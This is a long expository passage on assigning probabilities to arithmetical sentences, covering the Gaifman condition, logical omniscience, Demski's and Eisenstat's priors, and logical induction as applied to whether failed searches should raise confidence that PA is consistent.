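Every other sentence is equivalent to one that puts a string of quantifiers ("for all x", "for some y") in front of a checkable statement. Suppose the theorem holds for all sentences with k quantifiers, and consider "for some x, F(x)", where each of F(0), F(1) and so on has k quantifiers. If the sentence is true, then F(m) is true for some number m and has probability 1. F(m) implies the sentence, so the sentence has probability 1 too. If the sentence is false, then F(0), F(1) and so on are all false, and each has probability 0. The probability that at least one of the first n holds is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is also 0. By the Gaifman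 condition, the whole sentence has probability 0. A sentence of the form "for all x, F(x)" is equivalent to the negation of "for some x, not F(x)", so the theorem holds for it too. Repeating this step covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

Coherence alone is enough for the true "for some" sentences, but the false ones, such as "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", also require the Gaifman condition. The printed proof by Mercier and colleagues starts with sentences that have one "for some" and relies on PA proving all the true ones. This leaves out the false ones, but starting from checkable sentences instead covers them too.

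It follows that no formula of arithmetic can define P. A formula defines a function on sentences if it describes the function's values to any desired accuracy. Formulas can define every computable function and many uncomputable ones, including the function that maps each program to whether it halts. If a formula defined P, another formula could express "P(φ) = 1", and by the theorem that formula would be true of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists, because one could use it to build a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. Even someone who could solve the halting problem would therefore be unable to compute P.

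Gaifman and Snir had noticed the same obstacle in their own system. They proposed judging how hard a probability is to define only by its values for simple empirical sentences, which determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language, because the definable part of the reasoner's credences no longer covers any arithmetical claims. They also show that the Gaifman condition follows from the assumption that every possible world contains exactly the ordinary numbers, so someone who wants definable credences about arithmetic has to give up both the condition and the assumption.

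### What remains without the condition

Another reason to hesitate over the Gaifman condition comes from a principle that Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) discuss in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* and trace to Cournot, that an event of probability zero is impossible. In its strong form, the principle requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some model. The motivation is that a reasoner who starts with zero credence in a sentence can never raise it by conditioning, which Gaifman and Snir call dogmatism.

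Hutter and colleagues show that the strong principle is incompatible with the Gaifman condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of PA, such as M, so the strong principle requires a positive probability for it, while the Gaifman condition requires probability 0. A weaker version of the principle is compatible with the condition. In arithmetic, it could require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some model where every element has a name 0, 1, 2 and so on. The only such model of PA is the ordinary numbers, where "PA is inconsistent" is false, so the sentence still gets probability 0 under the Gaifman condition. A coherent reasoner who wants to leave some doubt about PA's consistency must therefore give up the Gaifman condition. Their doubt will then be about nonstandard proofs, and no search will reduce it.

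Dropping the condition does make the credences easier to define. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent assignments that are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the right value. The construction goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. No program can confirm that a refutation does not exist, but a program can assume there is none and revise its guess if it finds one. It revises its guess for each sentence only finitely many times. The accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0.

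This assignment is coherent, but it depends on the order of the list. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, the construction accepts it, because PA cannot refute it, and the credence in Con(PA) is then 0. A search for a refutation would never succeed, and the program would keep its guess forever.

Conditioning cannot change an assignment whose only values are 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues also use weighted mixtures of such assignments. For example, they can get a credence of 0.7 in Con(PA) by running the construction once from Con(PA) and once from its negation, then weighting the results 0.7 and 0.3. This credence is limit-computable, but it still does not respond to failed searches. In a related result, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if coherent credences of this kind converge to 1 on every true sentence of Con(PA)'s form, they must give arbitrarily low probability to some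 true sentences of a more complex form.

Mercier and colleagues are not satisfied with limit-computable credences, because the user never knows how close the current guess is to the final value, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about what happens in the limit, but they usually have some idea how quickly their estimates converge.

One cannot do better, because no coherent assignment over PA is computable. The proof turns a computable assignment into something that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. If a program could compute P to any accuracy, a second program could go through all sentences in order and, for each one, choose either the sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have a positive probability of being true together. At least one option always works, because the probabilities of the two options add up to the previous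 positive probability. The second program can find one by computing both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero.

The chosen sentences form a complete theory, one that settles every arithmetical sentence. The theory is consistent, because a contradiction would follow from finitely many of the chosen sentences, and those would then have probability 0 together. It includes every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0. A program could therefore decide every arithmetical sentence in a way consistent with PA, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. Approximating P only from below would not avoid this, because a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on the probability of φ, so P would still be computable.

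### Logical omniscience

Both sides of the dilemma rely on condition (1), which gives every theorem probability 1. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) explains how it follows from the usual definition of coherence. Credences are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Mathematical truths hold in every possible state, so a bet against one always loses, and a coherent person must be certain of them all.

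Garber finds it absurd to treat mathematical ignorance so differently from other ignorance. Not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Yuan's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten, although the digit is mathematically fixed and a coherent reasoner would know it.

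Because a coherent reasoner is omniscient, it also learns nothing from reading Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, or from checking Goldbach's conjecture for the first trillion even numbers. So the dilemma gives no special reason to distrust failed searches, since if it made them worthless as evidence, it would make mathematical proofs worthless as evidence too.

Garber started from Clark Glymour's puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in his new theory of gravity because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. If the oddity, e, was already certain, then P(e) = 1, and conditioning on e leaves the probability of the theory unchanged. The same calculation applies to Con_n(PA). Garber answers that Einstein learned something other than e, the mathematical fact that the theory implies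 e. An omniscient reasoner would already have known that fact, so even an account of learning in physics has to allow people to discover mathematical facts.

Garber suggests answering the separate question of why old evidence still supports a theory today by asking how much the evidence would have raised our confidence in the theory if we had not already known it. This does not help with failed searches, because a coherent reasoner cannot be ignorant of Con_n(PA), so there is no coherent credence from which to measure the increase.

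Some philosophers defend the omniscient standard as an ideal. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses Jennifer Carr's argument that norms for ideal reasoners avoid arbitrary choices about which human limitations to excuse. He holds that a requirement no computable agent can satisfy is not a norm for real agents. By that test, coherence over PA is not a norm for people or machines. Even if Carr is right about ideal reasoners, the ideal can't help us judge how much a real search is worth, because it gives every search the same value.

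### Relaxing the requirement

The statistician I. J. Good argued from 1950 onwards that probabilities can change through thought alone. A chess player's estimate of a position changes as they calculate, though nothing on the board has moved. On this view, someone can be unsure of Con_n(PA) before a search and certain of it afterwards.

Suppose a person starts with these credences:

| Possibility | Before the search |
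|---|---|
| PA is consistent | 0.6 |
| PA is inconsistent, but every contradiction has more than n symbols | 0.2 |
| PA has a contradiction of at most n symbols | 0.2 |

After a failed search through all proofs of up to n symbols, the credence in a short contradiction falls to 0, and its 0.2 must be redistributed between the other two possibilities. Dividing it in proportion to their credences raises the credence in consistency to 0.75. This agrees with Bayes' rule, since half of the person's doubt was about short contradictions and so m = 0.5. But the person could also move all of the 0.2 to longer contradictions, leaving the credence in consistency at 0.6, or even lower that credence to 0.5. As far as the person knows, all these results are coherent. Garber raises this objection against a model in which learning a logical fact only requires people to accept it and restore coherence. If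 credences can change through thought, a failed search can affect the credence in consistency, but something else has to determine the direction and size of the change.

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more precise change, replacing logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person, meaning whatever that person does not know to be false. People do not know all the consequences of what they know, so a false mathematical claim can be possible for them. They do not have to give a theorem probability 1 until they know it, or add the probabilities of two sentences until they know the sentences are incompatible. The betting argument still supports these weaker rules, because a bookmaker who knows no more mathematics than the person cannot construct a bet the person is sure to lose.

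The credences in the table satisfy Hacking's rules. When the search ends, a short contradiction is no longer possible for the person, and conditioning gives 0.75. The person also has to know that Con(PA) implies Con_n(PA), which is easy to see. The rules also apply to a search like Nelson's, which does not cover all proofs up to any given length. The person can think such an attempt would be fairly likely to succeed if PA were inconsistent, and its failure then raises their confidence that PA is consistent. But Hacking noted that the betting argument concerns credences at a single time. It does not by itself require anyone to update by conditioning, so the step from 0.6 to 0.75 needs a further assumption.

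Garber's solution keeps conditioning but adds a new sentence to the language for each claim of the form "A implies B", and treats it as having no internal structure. The reasoner knows all truths that depend only on words such as "and", "or" and "not", but may be uncertain about the new sentences. To give the new sentences some of their intended meaning, Garber requires that anyone certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B.

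We can treat a search result the same way, using one basic sentence, c, for "PA is consistent" and another, cₙ, for "PA has no contradiction of at most n symbols". Garber's requirement does not connect the two, so we have to add that c cannot be true while cₙ is false. Conditioning on cₙ then divides the credence in c by the credence in cₙ. With the numbers in the table, the credence in c rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.8, which is again 0.75. In this model, unlike the looser one that Garber criticises, the credence in c must rise whenever c had nonzero probability and cₙ was less than certain.

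Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach has serious internal difficulties, that it cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning has a simpler solution. Even if that is right about Einstein and Mercury, it does not help ordinary coherence here, because the evidence is a theorem and so always has probability 1. Howson's criticism is weaker against using basic sentences for search results, because this use requires only that a person can be uncertain how a computation will turn out.

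In 2004, Gaifman restricted coherence to a finite set of sentences that a person is considering. Within this set, a proof forces a sentence to have probability 1 only if every step of the proof is also in the set. A person can therefore see that Con(PA) implies Con_n(PA) without being certain of Con_n(PA), whose case-by-case proof is far too long to include. If they then learn that a search found no contradiction and condition on this result, their credence in Con(PA) rises as before.

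This approach also explains the difference between trivial and substantial searches. If n is so small that the set already contains a proof of Con_n(PA), the person is already certain of the result and learns nothing from the search. A search beyond that range can provide evidence, but Gaifman's rules do not determine its miss probability, and neither do Hacking's or Garber's. The rules would equally allow a table with 0.399 on longer contradictions and 0.001 on shorter ones, in which case the same search would have raised the credence from 0.6 to only about 0.6006.

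Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle way, in which a reasoner works out what follows from what they have learned without knowing every theorem in advance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a computable process of this general kind, which revises its probabilities as proofs come in.

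## Demski's prior and learning from proofs one at a time

A reasoner that learns from proofs must start with some probabilities, which Bayesians call a prior. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a prior for mathematical sentences by generating theories at random. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the random theory contains it. A program can approximate this prior, and its estimate that PA is consistent can rise when a search for contradictions fails. But the estimate never approaches certainty, and changing the prior so that such estimates always approach certainty has a drawback.

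### Random theories

The construction needs a way of drawing single sentences at random. Demski uses a simple grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability, which makes long sentences rarer than short ones. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, restates the idea with a plainer rule, under which a sentence of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ. The process then builds up a list:

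1. Start with an empty list, or with any axioms to be taken for granted.
2. Draw a sentence at random.
3. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences already on the list. Otherwise add it.
4. Return to step 2, and never stop.

For any sentence, the process eventually draws either it or its negation when the drawn sentence is consistent with the list, and adding that draw settles the question permanently. Demski proves that the resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so it is eventually added and has probability 1. If φ is on the list and implies ψ, no sentence that contradicts ψ can then be added, so ψ is eventually added and is at least as probable as φ.

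As a toy example, let C be "PA is consistent" and D be "PA has no contradiction of at most n symbols", so C implies D. Suppose these two and their negations are the only sentences. The process draws C and D with probability 1/3 each, and the longer sentences "not C" and "not D" with probability 1/6 each.

| First draw | Probability | Chance that C gets onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1/3 | 1 |
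| D | 1/3 | 2/3, since C is twice as likely to come up as "not C" |
| not C | 1/6 | 0 |
| not D | 1/6 | 0, since C implies D |

The probability of C is 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 0.556. A similar sum gives D a probability of 7/9.

### Accepting sentences until a refutation turns up

Step 3 requires checking whether a sentence contradicts a list, which no program can always do. Running the process exactly would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. One would use it to check whether the program that searches for a contradiction in the list halts.

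Such an oracle could determine whether a search for contradictions in PA ever halts, and the random process in effect uses it to do so. If the process starts from a weak arithmetic that can verify finite computations, it can accept C only if PA is consistent. The probability of C still stays below 1, because in other runs the process draws "PA is inconsistent" first and accepts it, which Gödel's second theorem allows.

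Demski's approximation replaces the oracle with a time limit. To estimate the probability of φ, a program generates random lists of sentences one after another, continuing each until it contains φ or "not φ". After adding each sentence, the program searches for a contradiction for t steps and removes the sentence if it finds one. It increases t with every list, and the estimate is the share of lists that contain φ. Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so lists with undetected contradictions become a vanishing share of the total, and the estimate converges to the exact probability.

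A discussion under *some miri workshop stuff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the last digit of the trillionth prime. The program has the axioms of arithmetic, but its check does not go far enough to find the prime. Its probabilities therefore respect the laws the check covers and otherwise favour simple theories. One reader objects that a weak check might rule out one digit and still give another a probability of 0.5, because it does not connect the two. The same reader suspects that generating and checking so many theories takes more work than proving the sentence. The reply is that random sampling is only one way to compute the distribution, and that a clever program could avoid much of the work.

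### What a failed search does

Suppose the process starts from the weak arithmetic, and suppose PA has no contradiction of up to n symbols. The weak arithmetic then proves D by a finite check, so the exact process always discards "not D". That leaves only C and "not C" as candidates, and C has probability 2/3 before anyone searches. A search that confirms D leaves C's probability at 2/3, as it must for any coherent reasoner.

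The approximation starts with a different estimate for C, because it keeps lists containing "not D" until it refutes that sentence. Until then, about 5/9 of its lists contain C. Once its check is long enough for the refutation, the share among new lists rises to 2/3, so the failed search has raised the estimate for C from 0.556 towards 0.667.

Bayes' rule gives a slightly different result. In the toy prior, D has an even chance of being true if C is false, so the miss probability is 0.5, and conditioning on D gives (5/9)/(7/9) = 5/7, or about 0.714. Conditioning discards all the lists that contain "not D", while the approximation draws new lists from the beginning with "not D" ruled out, which gives "not C" another chance to come first. Both methods raise the credence, but by amounts that depend on the lengths of the sentences, which are not evidence of where a contradiction in PA would lie.

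Convergence alone does not guarantee the rise either. Demski says only that the estimate for a general claim will tend to rise as the program confirms its instances, and that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a program can converge to coherent probabilities and still give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it proves it.

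Even if every search fails, the probability of C stays below 1 in the limit. The process can always draw "PA is inconsistent" before anything that excludes it, so with Hahn's weights that sentence keeps a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length. The remaining doubt could be large, since this is only a minimum and the sentence is just one negation sign longer than C. Demski acknowledges that seeing arbitrarily many instances does not take the probability of a general claim to 1. He notes that this fits first-order logic, which allows nonstandard models, but thinks it undesirable in other cases. Because some doubt about C always remains, the miss probability never falls below some positive number, however far the search goes.

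### Expecting the search to fail

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modify the prior by drawing programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly endless list of sentences, and the process accepts either the whole list or none of it. A short program can therefore introduce a general pattern at once.

They prove that a suitable approximation to this prior recognises patterns among theorems before it can find the proofs. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., producing φₙ in time polynomial in n, then the approximation's estimate for φₙ at its nth stage tends to 1 as n grows, even if the proofs quickly become too long for anyone to write down.

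Let φₙ be "PA has no contradiction of at most Ack(n, n) symbols", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. If PA is consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem, and a program can write them out quickly. The approximation therefore comes to assign high probability to φₙ even when no search could cover proofs of that length. The guarantee concerns the stage at which this happens, and computing a stage may take exponential time or longer. But Con(PA) does not become certain, because a program that prints only "PA is inconsistent" still has some chance of coming first. A comment under *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which discusses predictors of this kind, makes the same distinction between the probability of the nth instance, which goes to 1, and the probability of the general claim, which may stay below 1.

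### Learning from frequencies

People might estimate a realistic miss probability from the fraction of systems that survived a search of a certain length but later proved inconsistent. To use such a record, a prior has to learn from frequencies, which Demski's original prior does badly.

Hahn gives an example and credits the objection to Paul Christiano. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2), ... are true. The probability of any particular one should then be about 0.9. But the random process still accepts or rejects each sentence as if by a fair coin until it has rejected 10⁹⁹ of them, which takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences. Then it has to make all the rest true. It tends to reach the sentences with short descriptions first, so those keep a probability of about 0.5. In effect, the prior assigns a high probability to simple cases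 being exceptions to the general trend.

The modified prior has a related defect, though a narrower one than its critics first thought. According to *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, the defect depends on how observations enter the calculation. Suppose the reasoner watches a biased coin and adds each result as an axiom. Programs that guess every toss soon contradict one of these axioms, so their total weight shrinks exponentially, even if they guess heads with the right frequency. A program that makes no guess before the thousandth toss can't contradict any of the earlier results. Such programs come to dominate the prediction for the thousandth toss, even though they don't use the first 999 results. The problem disappears if the reasoner updates by Bayes' rule instead, because other draws then have to fill in the tosses that these programs left open. Those draws can be wrong, so programs that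 skip the early tosses lose weight about as fast as the rest.

The critics had in mind sequences that follow from the axioms already on the list, and for these, results do enter as axioms. The facts about whether each system in a catalogue has a contradiction of at most n symbols form such a sequence. The defect therefore remains in the case where one would want to estimate a miss probability from past systems.

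### The price of certainty

One might try to repair the prior so that failed searches do lead to certainty. It seems reasonable to ask that the probability of every true sentence of Con(PA)'s form converge to 1. This asks for less than the Gaifman condition, which covers sentences of every form. Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 that it is still too much to ask. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose workshop produced the result, summarises it in MIRI's *New report*. It can be put as follows:

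*Suppose a program produces a series of estimates for every sentence, the estimates converge to coherent probabilities P, and P(φ) = 1 for every true φ of the form "for all x, F(x)", where F is checkable. Then for every ε > 0 there is a true sentence S of the form "for all x there is a y such that G(x, y)", where G is checkable, with P(S) ≤ ε.*

To see why, take ε = 0.01. Gödel's coding lets us write a sentence S that refers to the program's estimates for S itself:

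*For every n there is a stage later than n at which the program's estimate for S is below 0.01.*

Suppose S is false. Then for some n, the sentence "Every estimate for S after stage n is at least 0.01" is true. It is a true "for all" sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies that S is false, so by coherence P(S) = 0. But the estimates converge to P(S), and they cannot converge to 0 while staying at or above 0.01. So S must be true, which means that the estimates fall below 0.01 infinitely often and their limit is at most 0.01.

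The theorem allows certainty that PA in particular is consistent. One can put Con(PA) on the list at the start, but then the certainty does not come from any search. The problem arises with a general rule that makes failed searches lead to certainty for every consistent system. Every checkable "for all" sentence is equivalent to saying that some program never halts, and so to the consistency of a weak arithmetic with that sentence added as an axiom. The general rule therefore requires certainty about all true sentences of this form, so the theorem applies.

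The drawback is being confidently wrong about S, when the point of using probabilities was to be unsure about hard sentences rather than wrong about them. The theorem also doesn't rule out errors about other sentences, and an error about S may matter less than those because S is a strange sentence that describes one's own estimates.

One suggestion from the workshop was to let the process draw only "for all" sentences. Arithmetic can refute every false one with a counterexample, so only true ones can stay on the list, and every true one eventually gets in. Con(PA) then has probability 1 if PA is consistent. This version loses coherence, because the list may never settle some of the more complex sentences, and the probabilities of such a sentence and its negation can add up to less than 1. The approximation would also treat each "for all" sentence as true from when it drew it until it found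 a refutation. Finding a contradiction would therefore make it reject Con(PA), but a failed search would not raise the probability it gives Con(PA).

### Moving a belief with true theorems

People mostly learn theorems from others, one at a time and in an order they do not control. The natural Bayesian model is a reasoner with a computable prior that conditions on each theorem it hears. The prior cannot be coherent over PA, but it can follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that whoever chooses the theorems can raise and lower such a reasoner's beliefs forever while telling it only truths.

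*Embedded Agency* compares probability to a scale with possible worlds as the weights. Learning a theorem removes the worlds in which it is false. A computable reasoner always leaves some impossible worlds on the scale because it has not recognised them as impossible. Someone who knows which worlds these are can remove them from only one side.

Demski credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It uses the fact that no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every theorem of PA in one and every sentence that PA refutes in the other. Let A be a sentence that the reasoner is unsure about. If every theorem had probability above 1/2 given A, every sentence that PA refutes would have probability below 1/2 given A, and a program could use these probabilities to do the sorting. So some theorem τ has probability at most 1/2 given A.

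The manipulator now announces "if A, then τ", which is a theorem because τ is. This rules out the worlds in which A is true and τ is false, which make up at least half the weight of A, and it rules out no worlds in which A is false. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half. The updated reasoner is still computable, so the manipulator can do this again with another theorem. Announcing theorems of the form "if not A, then τ" pushes the odds back up.

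Suppose A is Con(PA) and the reasoner starts at 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. If each of five announcements halves the odds, the credence drops to about 0.07, even though none of the five theorems has any real bearing on the consistency of PA. Demski suggests that something similar can happen to people with the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and learning this may make someone doubt the axiom.

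Demski had first proved a version for reasoners who condition on "PA proves φ" instead of on φ itself, so conditioning on provability does not remove the problem. Demski worries most that reasoners may do this to themselves through their choice of which proofs to look for. Mathematicians could end up distrusting an axiom system for no good reason if they examined only its surprising consequences, or trusting it too much if they examined only the surprising consequences of its being inconsistent.

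### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that prevents this manipulation, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior generates random lists as before but discards a sentence only if it contradicts the list by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always check. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the list as the order in which the reasoner learns sentences from the world. When φ is the fifth sentence it learns, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence is φ", not merely on φ.

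In the toy example, conditioning on D gave C a probability of 5/7. Conditioning instead on "the first announcement is D" gives 2/3, because C and "not C" then have the same relative chances of being announced as they would have had anyway.

A sentence that the announcements have not settled might be the next one drawn, so its probability cannot fall below its weight in the random draw. In the toy example, no series of announcements that leaves C open can push C's probability below 1/3. The same argument applies to "not C", so C's probability cannot rise above 5/6. The rule that protects the reasoner from a manipulator thus also prevents failed searches from making the reasoner certain. The protection is numerically weak for realistic sentences, since a sentence of length 100 has a minimum probability of only about 10⁻³⁰ under Hahn's weights.

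The prior does prevent probabilities from wavering forever. An open sentence's probability depends almost entirely on its relations to a finite number of other open sentences that have noticeable weight. The announcements can rule out only finitely many combinations of truth values among these, so any further changes eventually become negligible. The limit depends only on which sentences the world announces, not on their order. If the world announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA. Even so, a comment under *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* calls logical induction the "gold standard" for this kind of uncertainty. Logical induction also resists manipulation, but it is not exactly Bayesian.

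### Searches reported selectively

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski mentions a colleague's analogy of a pit of coloured balls. Someone who sees a handful of red balls should draw different conclusions depending on whether another person picked them out or they came up at random. Likewise, the conclusions someone draws from reports of failed searches should depend on how those reports were selected.

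Suppose ten people each search a system for contradictions in a different way. If the system is inconsistent, each has an independent 50% chance of finding a contradiction. A listener starts with a credence of 0.9 that the system is consistent. Hearing that all ten searches failed raises it to about 0.9999, while hearing that one search, chosen beforehand, failed raises it to 0.947. Now suppose someone who wants to promote the system looks at all ten results and reports a single failure. Even if the system were inconsistent, at least one search would fail with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999, so this true report raises the listener's credence only to about 0.9001.

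This calculation is easy because the listener knows how the reporter chose. In 2020 Demski sketched a proof that no computable listener can deal with selective reporting in general, even if the speaker never lies. Such a listener cannot meet three modest conditions together:

- It gives some probability to every computable way of choosing what to say.
- It is certain of a sentence once the speaker has asserted it.
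- It never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.

One possible speaker recites the theorems of PA in some computable order. After hearing enough of them, the listener can become more than 50 per cent confident that the speaker is doing this. It then expects to hear every theorem eventually, and it believes what it hears, so it must already give each theorem a probability above 1/2 and each sentence that PA refutes a probability below 1/2. A program could then use the listener's probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

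Eisenstat's prior is computable because it drops the first condition. It assumes that announcements come from a fixed random draw, and it gives probability zero to a speaker who announces only theorems of PA forever. Its probabilities converge whatever the speaker does, but a reasoner using it cannot learn that a speaker is reporting only the searches that failed. Searchers can avoid much of this problem by announcing beforehand which searches they will run and then publishing every result.

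## What a logical inductor comes to believe about consistency

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as proofs come in. If PA is consistent, it comes to assign high probability to the failure of searches for a contradiction in PA, even searches far too long to carry out. But its probability for Con(PA), the statement that there is no contradiction of any length, never approaches 1. Both results follow from one condition about betting, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. There is no theorem that failed searches raise the probability of Con(PA).

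### A market in sentences

The condition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. On each day n, the market sets a price P_n(φ) for every sentence φ, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price.

A *deductive process* releases theorems into this market. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* are programs that take the prices so far as input and output orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

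Some shares take very long to pay out and others never do, so there has to be a way of valuing a trader's holdings in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues use "plausible worlds". A plausible world on day n labels every sentence true or false, respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems released so far true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed limit in any plausible world, while its highest net worth across those worlds grows without limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

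*A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.*

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the process releases the theorem, because every share is then worth $1. The trader risks only what it spent before the release. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to rise. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If PA proves "φ or ψ", one share of each is worth at least $1 in total, so a trader can exploit a market that keeps selling the pair for 50 cents.

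Yuan describes the criterion as a weak version of the usual betting argument for coherence. Unlike a coherent reasoner, a logical inductor may accept bets that are bound to lose money. It may even lose a great deal, as long as no efficient trader can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. Because the criterion is weaker, a computable process can meet it, even though no computable process is coherent over PA.

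### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one large trader. It includes a copy of each trader for each budget and scales down the copy's orders so that its losses cannot exceed that budget in any plausible world. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

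Such prices might not exist if traders' orders could jump suddenly as prices change. For example, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the combined trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it cannot gain. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying one list of prices after another.

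Suppose only two traders bet on the sentence "this search will find no contradiction". At a price of p, trader A orders 10 × (0.9 − p) shares and trader Z orders 10 × (0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. If A has weight 1/2 and Z has weight 1/4, their weighted orders cancel at a price of about 0.767. When the search ends without a contradiction, A has gained about 23 cents on every share and Z has lost the same amount. If this keeps happening, Z uses up its budget and its orders shrink to nothing, so the price of the next such sentence moves up to 0.9. A trader that buys at prices up to 99 cents can then push it higher. Failed searches therefore raise the inductor's probability that later searches will fail.

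No efficient trader can exploit these prices. If one could, some budget would be large enough never to restrict it, so the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains. The other traders could lose at most $2 in total, because all the weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader would gain without limit. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true, and its total gain therefore never exceeds $1.

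### Trust in bounded searches

Let f be any computable function, and let B_n be the sentence "PA has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols". If PA is consistent, then

*P_n(B_n) tends to 1 as n grows.*

The modified version of Demski's prior gives the same guarantee. The function can grow arbitrarily fast, because B_n contains only the function's definition and so stays short.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of B_n on day n fell below 0.99 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the process confirmed the sentence, and then repeat. PA proves every B_n by a finite check, so each share eventually pays $1 and brings a profit of at least one cent. The trader never has more than $1 at stake, yet its profits grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. The same argument works for any other number below 1.

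The trader may have to wait a very long time to collect. If f(n) is Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, the first three sentences are about proofs of up to 3, 7 and 61 symbols. The fourth is about proofs of up to roughly 2^(2^(2^65536)) symbols, and by Friedman's lower bound on the length of consistency proofs, any PA proof of it would be too long to store. A real trader betting on this series would therefore collect at most three times. The theorem is still correct, because it doesn't limit how long a trader may wait.

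The theorem also covers systems stronger than the one that supplies the inductor's theorems. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that receives only theorems of PA comes to expect bounded searches for a contradiction in ZFC to fail. PA can check any finite set of ZFC proofs, even though it cannot prove Con(ZFC).

All these guarantees assume that the released theorems are consistent with each other. If the process released the theorems of an inconsistent PA, eventually no plausible worlds would be left. No trader's net worth could grow after that, so any prices would meet the criterion. Someone who doubts PA can avoid this by running the process on a weak arithmetic that can verify finite computations. If PA is consistent, the price of B_n on day n still tends to 1. If PA is inconsistent, the weak arithmetic eventually proves the inconsistency, and the price of Con(PA) tends to 0.

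### Recognising inconsistent systems early

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these theorems are unimpressive by themselves. A simple rule, which accepts every system as consistent until someone finds a contradiction in it, would satisfy them too. It would also reject every inconsistent system in the end, but only after someone had found the contradiction. Their next theorem sets logical inductors apart from this rule:

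*Suppose a program lists inconsistent systems T_1, T_2, T_3, ..., producing T_n in time polynomial in n. Then P_n("T_n is inconsistent") tends to 1.*

For example, let T_n be PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction in at most Ack(n, n) symbols". T_10 is the short system described earlier, whose shortest contradiction is enormous. The simple rule would keep accepting such systems for as long as anyone could run it, while a logical inductor comes to reject T_n by day n.

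The same trading argument applies to shares in "T_n is inconsistent". These shares pay out when the process releases that sentence as a theorem, which can happen long before anyone could write down the contradiction. In this example the wait is short, because PA can carry out the general argument that every T_n is inconsistent. The result also covers lists with no such general argument, where the wait may be as long as it takes to find each contradiction.

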